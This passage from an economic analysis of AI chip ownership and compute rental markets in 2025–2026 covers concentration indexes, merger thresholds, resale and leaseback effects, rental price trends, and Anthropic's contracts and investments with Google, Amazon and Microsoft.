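Their real holdings are 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11.25% and 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, which gives

625 + 306.25 + 156.25 + 126.56 + 25 ≈ 1,239

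The smaller owners add little to the index. CoreWeave, with about 852,000 H100-equivalents, adds 18 points, and SpaceX's AI business, with about 550,000, adds 8. The remaining 22% or so belongs to owners whose individual shares nobody has published. If none of them is bigger than CoreWeave, which is probably the sixth-largest owner, together they add at most 93 points. The index for all AI chips is therefore between about 1,265 and 1,360.

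The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, defines a market as highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. Five equal firms would give an index of 2,000, and six would give 1,667. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also reviews mergers, presume a merger to be illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption with evidence. In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson confirmed that the guidelines remained in effect.

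The agencies watch concentration because economists have associated it with follow-the-leader pricing, stagnation, and higher prices or profit margins (The Monopoly Problem, 2026, in *Merger Law*). But the thresholds apply only to mergers, so Google could double its share by buying chips without triggering them.

The concentration score for AI chip ownership is 1,265 to 1,360, well below the 1,800 line. This offers limited reassurance because the result depends on treating all the world's AI chips as one market.

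### Choosing the market

A start-up that needs capacity cannot use a chip that is selecting advertisements for Facebook. Competition authorities define a market by the alternatives that customers would accept. They ask whether a single firm that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise the price by a small amount, typically 5%. If too many customers would switch to an alternative, the proposed market is too narrow and has to include it.

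For a company that rents compute, the obvious market to measure is chips for rent. This excludes Meta, which had no cloud business at the end of 2025, and SpaceX, which started renting out capacity only in 2026. The remaining companies are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and the smaller neoclouds. If we assume the smaller neoclouds hold 2 million H100-equivalents in total, the index is about 2,050, and the market is highly concentrated.

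This calculation treats all of Google's chips as if they were for rent. Counting only the half that goes to its cloud business lowers the index to about 1,740, just under the 1,800 threshold. Even that half includes chips that run Gemini for business customers. Microsoft and Amazon also keep an unknown number of chips for their own use, so the true figure could be above or below 1,800.

Suppose Google wanted to buy CoreWeave. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so if the market includes all chips, the increase would be 2 × 25 × 4.26, or about 213.

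| Market | Index before the merger | Increase | Merged share | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 1,265–1,360 | 213 | 29% | No |
| All chips of companies that rent them out | about 2,050 | 385 | 39% | Yes |
| The same, with half of Google's chips | about 1,740 | 279 | 27% | Yes |

The merger passes both tests in the broadest market, although the merged share is only just below 30%. The agencies would presume it illegal in either version of the rental market. Google's lawyers would argue for the broad market and the agencies for a narrow one, and the outcome could depend on who wins that argument.

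A developer that wants to train a frontier model has fewer alternatives still, because it needs a very large number of closely connected chips. Ten neoclouds with 10,000 chips each can't replace one cluster of 100,000. The market narrows as training runs get larger. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One such run therefore needs at most about 40,000 H100-equivalents, which many owners could supply.

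Most known clusters of half a million H100-equivalents are already taken. Abilene serves OpenAI. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and houses much of Anthropic's compute. A newcomer wanting a cluster that size would have to wait for a new one or outbid an existing tenant.

Nobody can calculate a reliable concentration index for this market. *AI Chip Owners* reports that Epoch AI's records of individual large data centres cover only a minority of the world's AI compute, and few owners announce their spare capacity. When market shares are difficult to measure, the American guidelines allow the agencies to count significant competitors instead. That count is probably below ten for the largest clusters, and it could be close to zero for a tenant that needs one this year.

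### Cloud revenue

Revenue is another way to measure the sellers, and most large ones report it every quarter. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to data from the market research firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The table compares shares of that spending with shares of AI compute.

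| Company | Share of AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | 19% |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 26% |
| Meta | 11% | no cloud business |
| Oracle | 5% | 4% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 2% |
| SpaceX | 3% | 3% |

Amazon owns half as much AI compute as Google but has a much larger share of cloud revenue. This is partly because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage, databases and web hosting, which need no AI chips and which Amazon has sold for far longer. Google also keeps many of its chips for its own use. Cloud revenue share therefore understates Google's position in AI compute and probably overstates Amazon's.

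Anthropic is also on Synergy's list, with 2%, although it rents nearly all the chips it uses. The same chip can therefore bring in revenue twice, once when Anthropic pays the company it rents from and again when a customer pays Anthropic for Claude. Counting chips instead of revenue avoids this problem.

The revenue figures, which are more recent than the ownership data, suggest that concentration has begun to fall after rising. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61% of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. In 2026 their rounded shares add up to 61%. The sum of the squared shares of the five largest sellers (the fifth is China's Alibaba, with 4%) fell from about 1,435 points in 2025 to about 1,325 in 2026. Most of the fall came from Amazon, whose share dropped from 29% to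 26%.

SpaceX, previously outside the top ten, is now sixth. This is the clearest sign in the figures that firms with capacity built for their own models can take sales from the established clouds. But SpaceX has only three percent of the market, and much of that comes from a single tenant, Anthropic. Haranas quotes Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, who expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

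### Leases and leasebacks

A lease changes who uses a chip but not who owns it. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, about 300,000 H100-equivalents changed users. Applying that change to the December 2025 estimates would raise Anthropic's use from 1.19 million to 1.49 million and lower SpaceXAI's from 615,000 to 315,000. The ownership figures, and the index based on them, would stay the same.

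A sale and leaseback does the reverse. The owner sells an asset to investors for cash and keeps using it by immediately renting it back. Amazon was planning such a deal for about $8 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (Deutscher, 2026). A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets of one deal, would take over the chips, raise money from outside investors, mostly as debt, and lease the chips to Amazon. The arrangement would take the chips and the debt off Amazon's balance sheet, which could help its credit rating.

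Deutscher estimates from the price that the deal covers between 114,000 and 133,000 Grace Blackwell units. Each unit contains two GPUs, and each GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total would be roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The total would be lower if the $8 billion also pays for racks and networking. In a strict count of legal owners, Amazon's share would fall from 12.5% to 9.5% and a new owner would appear with 3%. The five companies' combined share would drop by three percentage points, and the index would fall by about 57. But Amazon would still run the same machines in the same buildings, and customers would have no new seller to buy from.

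Epoch AI's method avoids this mistake by identifying the company that controls the chips rather than their legal owner. Its 71% figure is therefore partly a measure of control, and deals like Amazon's should not change it. Investors who want to know what Amazon legally owns need to consult its accounts.

In November Amazon agreed to a similar deal for buildings. A Blackstone investment trust is buying 75% of two joint ventures that own 13 new data-centre shells, in a deal worth about $5 billion, and Amazon will lease the shells back for up to 32 years, according to Rojas (2026), in *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*. The shells have a power supply but no computers, so the sale transfers no chips. A start-up that wants to rent machines in them will still have to deal with Amazon.

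## Whether resale weakens or strengthens market power

Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices high or terms poor without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Concentration makes market power more likely but does not guarantee it, because even a few very large owners have little power over a start-up that can easily rent elsewhere. When a company such as SpaceX rents out spare capacity, the start-up has another possible supplier, which should weaken the other sellers' market power. But an established seller may lease that capacity before the start-up can, or the new seller may draw customers away from the neoclouds, which are more fragile than the hyperscalers.

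### The case for more competition

The optimistic argument is that resale increases the supply of compute for rent, which lowers rents and lets in developers who could not afford compute before.

The first step clearly holds if the machine was idle. If it was busy, the rental market gains only what the holder's own products lose, and the holder may then need to rent a replacement. Late in 2026 Musk publicly asked other companies for capacity to run Grok, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). He wanted to use the part of Colossus II that SpaceX had not rented out entirely for training. He would consider only GB300s, which are among Nvidia's newest chips, and only if they were already running. Any capacity SpaceX rents this way must be subtracted from the supply it has added.

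Resale may also add supply indirectly, because a developer takes a smaller risk in ordering chips if it can rent out those it doesn't need. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) argue in *Meta Compute* that this is true of Meta. They count more than five gigawatts that Meta contracted from outside suppliers in the first half of 2026, and they expect it to keep ordering because it has several profitable uses for the capacity if its AI laboratory disappoints. This is a forecast about one company, but it is a better reason to accept the first step than the transfer of existing chips.

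The third step assumes that price keeps small developers out. For most of 2026, availability was at least as big a problem. 凤凰网 cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the market for leases of under three years had almost stopped. Large laboratories and hyperscalers, which can borrow more easily, had reserved nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years. A 10% cut in rents does not help a start-up that cannot find chips to rent.

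Lower rents also help the leading developers. Under the October terms, a 10% cut in rent would save Anthropic about $310 million a month at SpaceX alone. Cheaper compute may therefore let a small developer train its first good model without bringing it closer to the largest developers.

### Six spare units

The second step, from more supply to lower rents, depends on how the established sellers respond. Economists often study such responses with a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, each seller decides how much to offer, taking the amounts others offer as given, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. The model suits compute fairly well, since sellers order chips months ahead and then rent out what they have.

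Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to provide. A seller that offers *q* units while the others together offer *R* earns

profit = (100 − *R* − *q* − 10) × *q*

which is highest when

*q* = (90 − *R*) ÷ 2

With three identical sellers, *R* equals 2*q*, so each offers 22.5 units. Total output is 67.5 and the price is 32.5, more than three times the cost.

Suppose a company from outside the trade rents out 6 spare units. This leaves less demand for the three sellers, and each does best by cutting its output to 21 units. Total output is 63 + 6 = 69, and the price falls to 31. Because the three sellers have withdrawn 4.5 units between them, customers get only 1.5 more than before. Resale weakens the sellers here, but by much less than the size of the lease suggests. A fourth full competitor, able to provide as many units as it liked at a cost of 10 each, would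 bring the price down to 28.

If one of the three sellers leases the 6 units instead, the price stays at 32.5. That seller still earns the most by offering 22.5 units in total, so it rents out the 6 and provides 6 fewer of its own.

In the example, an established seller would not profit from buying up spare capacity to keep rents high. Suppose the cost of 10 is the price of each chip, which the holder of the spare units has already paid. By renting out the units itself, the holder takes in 6 × 31 = 186. A seller that leased them would save 60 on chips of its own and earn 506.25 instead of 441 from its customers, so it would bid at most 125.25. No single seller would bid enough, because the other two would share the benefit of the higher price without contributing to the bid. Only a seller with no rivals would bid more than the holder could earn alone.

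The result also changes if the holder would spend more than about a third of its revenue on sales staff, software and support. It then does better to accept the 125.25. SpaceX had no cloud business when it signed Anthropic and Google, which may be one reason it began with a few very large tenants, one of them an established seller.

This all assumes that sellers can get as many chips as they want. Suppose instead that each of the three can get only 15 units. Total output is 45, the price is 55, and every seller would rent out more if it could. Another 6 units then raise output to 51 and lower the price to 49, whether a newcomer or an established seller holds them, because no seller has a reason to withhold capacity. This holds in the example as long as each established seller has no more than 19.5 units of its own.

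Google signed its lease with SpaceX during a severe shortage, so the leased chips probably added to what Google could offer instead of replacing chips it would have bought. But the lease can run until mid-2029. If chips become plentiful before then, Google could keep the leased chips and buy fewer of its own, as the leasing seller does in the first version of the example.

The same issue arises when a hyperscaler leases a cluster from a neocloud and rents it to an AI developer, a common arrangement described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because the hyperscaler has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler keeps a share of the revenue. The developer rents from an established seller, but the neocloud might never have built the cluster without the hyperscaler's backing.

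### Spare capacity as a deterrent

The pessimistic argument starts from an older idea about unused capacity. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), the economist Michael Spence argued that an established firm may build more than it needs in order to keep others out. A newcomer that sees the unused machines has to expect that the firm will respond to its entry by switching them on and driving the price down, so it may stay out without the firm ever having to use them.

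Avinash Dixit questioned part of this in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). A newcomer will consider what the established firm would do after entry. Flooding the market would also hurt the established firm, so its threat to do so may not be credible. In Dixit's account, capacity deters entry because the firm has already paid for it and can use it cheaply.

With the same demand as before, one established seller faces one possible newcomer. Each unit costs 10, of which 9 is for chips and 1 is for running them. Alone, the established seller buys chips for 45 units and charges 55. If the newcomer then enters, an extra unit costs the established seller only 1, because it already has the chips, while the newcomer has to pay 10. The established seller offers 36 units, the newcomer offers 27, and the price is 37. The newcomer earns 27 on each of its 27 units, or 729 in total. If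 both had bought their chips at the same time, each would have offered 30 units, and the newcomer would have earned 900. A newcomer with set-up costs of 800 would therefore enter if both bought at the same time, but not if the established seller had bought first.

A larger stock of chips would not strengthen this effect. Even if the established seller had enough chips for 100 units, it would use only 36 after entry, and the newcomer can work that out. Spence's idle machines are therefore a weaker threat than they seem, though machines already paid for are a serious threat.

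SpaceX, for example, is looking for tenants from early 2027 for a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia model, because Anthropic will not renew its lease, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. It is asking about $5 an hour for each GPU, roughly 23% below the going rate. SpaceX has already paid for these chips, so it gains from any rent above the cost of running them and their value to Grok. A neocloud that still has to buy its chips needs a rent that covers their price too.

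When rents fall far enough, owners such as SpaceX and Meta will probably take many of their chips back for their own use, so a newcomer would face less competition from spare capacity in bad years than in good ones. This protects the newcomer only partly, because chips poorly suited to their owner's needs will stay on the market at almost any rent. A neocloud that loses its profits in good years to competition from spare capacity may also not have saved enough to survive the bad ones.

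New sellers also keep entering the market. 凤凰网 describes an Nvidia programme that is bringing more than 600 megawatts into service with Firmus, Zankore, SharonAI, GMI and other partners, mostly for leases of one to three years. These projects suggest that the large owners' fleets do not deter every newcomer. But the partners have Nvidia's backing, so their entry is little evidence of how a newcomer that has to borrow on its own would fare.

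### Anchor customers and neocloud debt

Neoclouds depend on a small number of large customers, partly because of how they borrow. A neocloud signs a four- or five-year contract with a customer that is almost certain to pay, then borrows against the contract to buy chips. The customer's payments repay the loan over the same period. If the neocloud loses such a customer, it loses revenue and the means to finance its next cluster.

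Meta is such a customer. *Meta拟出售云算力，引发AI算力过剩担忧* (郑, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in March 2026 to buy $27 billion of computing power from Nebius over five years. In April, Meta expanded an earlier $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave by about $21 billion, running until 2032. When news of Meta's own cloud plan broke in July, Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm DA Davidson, warned that the two neoclouds relied on Meta's orders to grow and that Meta might no longer need either company.

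Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues disagree. By their count, Meta has signed deals for nearly ten gigawatts since early 2024, and it now gets most of its additional capacity from other companies. They expect it to keep ordering from CoreWeave and Nebius, since it could pay a neocloud's margin and still profit from reselling at SpaceX's prices. Existing contracts also give the neoclouds several years of revenue. But the argument depends on high resale prices, because Meta will have less reason to rent from neoclouds for resale if prices fall.

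The neoclouds have problems that would exist without resale. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 15% by late October, a sign that lenders saw a substantial risk. Parekh also relays a count that Nvidia had given up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default. Nvidia had also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reports a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent.

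If a neocloud fails, someone else will buy its chips and rent them out. The effect on market power depends on the buyer. If another neocloud bought them, tenants would have one fewer seller but a stronger alternative to the hyperscalers. If Google or Microsoft bought them, tenants would just have one fewer alternative.

### Leases for the largest buyers

The SpaceX leases suited very few tenants. Anthropic's and Google's leases each covered more than 100,000 GPUs, while Fennel, the invented start-up, needs 1,500. Even if such leases increase supply, they may not give smaller developers any more access to computing power.

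SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of contract. Rentals of under three months are often capacity that a seller has left over, although some sellers specialise in them. Contracts of three months to about three years serve smaller laboratories and companies with AI products. Contracts of four or five years go mainly to the large AI laboratories, which rent 50 or 100 megawatts (about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s) or more at a time and have a say in the design of the cluster.

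Small buyers without contracts seem to have paid several times more than buyers with them. In early 2026, customers competed to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s, another recent Nvidia chip, on interruptible terms, which are normally the cheapest. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports that privately negotiated B200 deals averaged $3.82 an hour in April, 27% below the list price. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and the private deals may have been negotiated earlier.

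SpaceX had few competitors for its very large, short leases. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that neoclouds cannot offer such leases because they need a customer committed for several years before they can finance a large cluster. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could, but they see more valuable long-term uses for their chips. That left Oracle and Meta as the only other plausible sellers. By the same analysis, SpaceX earned about three times as much per megawatt from Anthropic as other compute sellers charged, and four times as much from Google.

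Part of that premium pays for the right to leave at 90 days' notice. But Google paid more than the price of ordinary on-demand and short-term rentals, which are also flexible. The rest of the premium is hard to explain unless few sellers could provide so many chips at once. If so, resale created a new seller with market power, and Meta's entry would put more direct pressure on SpaceX's prices than on CoreWeave's.

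Large leases can still help small buyers indirectly. If Anthropic gets its chips from SpaceX, it stops competing for other sellers' chips, which leaves them for everyone else. In the spring, however, SemiAnalysis found that the large laboratories were renewing their leases on old H100 and H200 clusters and also renting under shorter contracts, so little capacity returned to the market. By November capacity had begun to return, because Anthropic was giving up the 50,000 H200s.

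### What share prices can show

On 1 July 2026, the day of the reports about Meta's cloud plan, CoreWeave's shares closed 13.9% lower and Nebius's 17% lower, while Meta's rose 8.8% (Deutscher 2026, *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*). Given the timing, the news probably caused much of the movement. Investors evidently expected the plan to raise Meta's profits and lower the neoclouds'.

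Investors may have had quite different reasons. If they expected Meta to undercut the neoclouds, tenants stood to gain from lower rents. If they expected Meta to cancel orders, the neoclouds would be weaker and tenants might later have fewer sellers to choose from. Or they may have taken Meta's plan as a sign that the whole industry had built too much. Other share prices that day fit this last explanation. 郑 reports that the memory makers Micron and SanDisk fell more than 10% and the chip designer AMD fell 6.9%, although none of them rents out compute.

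The falls in share prices can also exaggerate how much investors have lowered their estimates of these businesses, because shares represent what is left of a company's value after its debts. Suppose a neocloud is worth 100 and owes 60, so its shares are worth 40. If investors lower their estimate of the whole business by 6%, to 94, the shares are worth 34, a fall of 15%, which is similar to CoreWeave's.

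The tenants' share prices would be more informative, since lower rents should raise them, but Anthropic, the most likely first tenant, had not yet sold shares to the public.

Neocloud share prices have been a poor guide to GPU rental prices. In the spring, SemiAnalysis noted that the shares were near the bottom of their range for the previous six to twelve months while H100 rental prices were climbing steeply. In the autumn, CoreWeave and Nebius lost roughly half their value in a month (Thoelcke, 2026, *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*). The press gave reasons that had little to do with resale, citing CoreWeave's debt in mid-October (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*) and spending signals from Microsoft and Alphabet at the end of the month (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*).

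### Rents through 2026

Rental prices are better evidence, but they are hard to measure. Most large contracts are private, and sellers are slow to change their advertised prices. On-demand sellers often keep theirs fixed for months, so in a shortage, machines become unavailable before prices rise. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

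Rental prices before 2026 give the optimists some support. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that H100 rents fell from $8 an hour in late 2024 to between $2.85 and $3.50 in December 2025, as more than 300 providers entered the market. The $8 figure probably exaggerates the fall, since an index that Crosley also cites was already at $3.06 in September 2024. That index dropped to $2.36 by June 2025. Both measures fell, as one would expect when many new sellers arrive.

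Rental prices then rose even though those sellers were still in the market. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and also arranges some deals. It attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, while higher memory prices delayed new clusters. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

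Rents kept rising after SpaceX's leases of May and June, with B200 rents up 48% between late August and late November, according to Parekh's November issue of *AI* (2026). The optimistic argument could still be right, because rents might have risen further without the leases. The leases were also small compared with the supply of new chips. The GPUs in SpaceX's two June leases equal less than 3% of the 16.3 million AI chips shipped in 2026, a JPMorgan estimate that Parekh quotes. No study seems to have separated the effect of resale from everything else that moved rents in 2026.

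In November, several measures began to fall. The weekly figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Parekh is the source for the figures from Ornn, a company that publishes an index of completed deals. The B300 and GB300 are later versions of the B200 and GB200.

| Measure | Chip | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's price for small clusters | Blackwell | from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 | 钛媒体 |
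| Contract prices in November | B300, GB300 | down 10% | 凤凰网 |
| Ornn index since mid-October | B300 | down 24% | Parekh |
| Ornn index since early November | H200 | down 16% | Parekh |
| Ornn index since early November | B200 | down about 9% | Parekh |
| Implied price, week to 28 November | B300 | down 5.7% to $10.85 | EconoTimes |
| Implied price, week to 28 November | B200 | up 4.7% to $9.52 | EconoTimes |

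Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. The market rate for an H200 was $6.53 in late November, more than twice the October index for the H100, although the two chips differ mainly in memory. The indexes probably cover different kinds of deals, so changes within one index are more reliable than comparisons between two.

SpaceX's price cut is the most direct evidence that resale can help small customers. These customers had been paying considerably more per GPU than Anthropic and Google, and the cut brought their price to about the same level. A seller that can charge its weakest customers extra has market power over them, and by late November SpaceX had apparently lost much of that power.

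Spare capacity explains only part of the general fall in rents. 凤凰网 lists three sources of new supply: the 600 megawatts from Nvidia's partners, about 300 megawatts that a new American export rule has taken from overseas customers, and up to three gigawatts that SpaceX is building and plans to offer on short leases. SpaceX's supply is still only planned, but it would be by far the largest of the three, equivalent to about 1.4 million GB300s at SemiAnalysis's conversion rate.

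According to SemiAnalysis, trade in shorter leases had resumed after months of very few deals, and the 10% fall in price reflects real supply rather than weak demand. Buyers can now bargain over orders of up to 20,000 GB300s for delivery from February 2027, which should help the small laboratories that had been shut out. This supports the third step of the optimistic argument better than anything earlier in the year, though the evidence is offers for 2027, not machines that small laboratories are already using.

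Musk disputes that rents are falling everywhere. In a post on 28 November, he wrote that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting much more expensive and SpaceX's average rent was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying so because he is selling such clusters, but the claim is plausible because few companies own very large ones. If he is right, sellers are competing more for tenants that run models or train small ones, while tenants that want to train frontier models still have only a handful of sellers to choose from, now including SpaceX.

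Investors have begun to worry about a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply that is testing the belief that demand is insatiable. JPMorgan expects chip shipments to rise to 23.3 million in 2027. A real glut would lower rents for everyone, but it would also bring back the first version of the Cournot example, in which sellers hold back capacity and control of the spare units matters. Indebted neoclouds would suffer most, since hyperscalers can use surplus chips in their own products.

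A glut would also produce more small resellers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI start-ups may have committed to more servers than they need. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters because chips were so scarce. A start-up that sublets because it has too many chips has less bargaining power than those tenants had and, like the invented tenant Quill, may have to accept less rent than it pays.

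## When the supplier is also a rival and an investor

Fennel, the invented start-up that serves an insurer, rents its 1,500 chips from Quill. If Quill launched its own chat service, Fennel would be buying its most important input from a competitor. This would expose Fennel to several risks that are easy to confuse.

A firm depends on a supplier to the extent that losing the supplier would harm it before it could find a replacement. Fennel depends heavily on Quill if finding other chips would take three months, and hardly at all if it would take a day, whether or not anyone behaves badly.

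Hold-up means demanding worse terms once the other side has committed itself. Say Fennel has adapted its software to Quill's chips, and moving would cost it $3.3 million in engineering time and lost sales. When Fennel needs to renew its lease for six months, Quill can charge up to about $0.50 per GPU-hour more than the going rate of $2.20 before Fennel would do better to leave ($3.3 million ÷ 6.57 million GPU-hours). Any supplier, rival or not, can do this to a tenant that would find it expensive to leave.

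Foreclosure is when a supplier refuses or degrades supply to weaken a rival that depends on it. Quill might refuse to renew the lease, or repair Fennel's machines slowly, so that the insurer switches to Quill's chat service. Quill would be giving up rent to win Fennel's customers, whereas in a hold-up it wants Fennel to stay and pay more.

Quill might also take the chips back only because its own service has grown. Fennel suffers just as much, but Quill has done only what most firms would do with their own machines. Outsiders can see that capacity was withdrawn but not why, so they often cannot tell foreclosure from a supplier meeting its own needs first.

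### What Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic is the best-documented real case, because it had to describe its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed a registration statement, which contains the prospectus, on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum spending in the first amendment and adds yearly averages.

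| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage", according to the passage quoted by Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. If it spends too little with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions:

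shortfall payment = minimum spending − actual spending

If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion and get no computing for it. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches that agreement and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

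The three minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had promised to spend on computing and infrastructure as of 2 November. The second amendment raised Anthropic's total commitment to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due within a year of 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The minimums make a later hold-up easier, though they are not a hold-up themselves, since Anthropic agreed to them before it was bound. If Anthropic moves work from Google to a cheaper seller and falls below the minimum, it pays for the same computing twice. Google therefore has some freedom to set terms the contract leaves open, such as how soon Anthropic gets the newest chips or the price of extra capacity, which Anthropic has needed a great deal of in 2026.

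### Shares, loans and conditional financing

All three suppliers have invested in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, with $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion in non-voting preferred shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of such shares under an agreement signed in March. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to 張's *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* (2026).

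Zinner sets out the conditions on which Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic more money. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, provided that it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts with other companies. Google may postpone the part tied to revenue. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion. It releases each one when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon, so Anthropic gets the money faster if it uses more of Amazon's machines.

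These investments give the suppliers little formal control. Their shares carry no votes, and the agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Anthropic's cash also weakens the threat to withhold the remaining $35 billion. The company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Anthropic can't buy chips when nobody has any to sell, so the suppliers' hold over it now comes mainly from the computing power they provide.

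Google, Amazon and Microsoft have a second source of leverage over Anthropic because they sell Claude to their own cloud customers. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. When Amazon sells Claude, Anthropic reportedly pays for the computing and then gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit. 張 also reports that Anthropic was unhappy with how slowly Amazon's engineers added new Claude features to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. A rival could use such delays to weaken Claude, but slow software work has many innocent causes, and the engineers themselves complained that they could not customise Anthropic's models very far.

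### The FTC's 2025 report and its aftermath

The FTC examined partnerships like these when they were much smaller. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

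The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, a claim on part of their revenue, and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The partners also shared computing power, intellectual property and confidential technical and financial information. The staff were concerned that these terms might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers in the partnerships to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors could not see.

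The staff raised these concerns about what could happen but did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the report.

No American case against the three partnerships seems to have followed. In March 2025 the Department of Justice, which had won a case over Google's monopoly in search, dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and asked instead for advance notice of new ones. That month, the British competition authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Regulators have since taken an interest in Anthropic's ties to the three cloud providers, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026).

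Later events only partly support the staff's concerns. The sums have grown enormously, and an investor can still be a developer's main supplier. In the accounts Cape Fear Advisors examined in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. The fear that developers would be stuck with one cloud looks weaker, because Anthropic added Microsoft in 2025 and SpaceX in 2026, and OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft.

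### Warnings to investors

Anthropic raised some of the same concerns in its registration statement. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs, and use that to compete with Anthropic.

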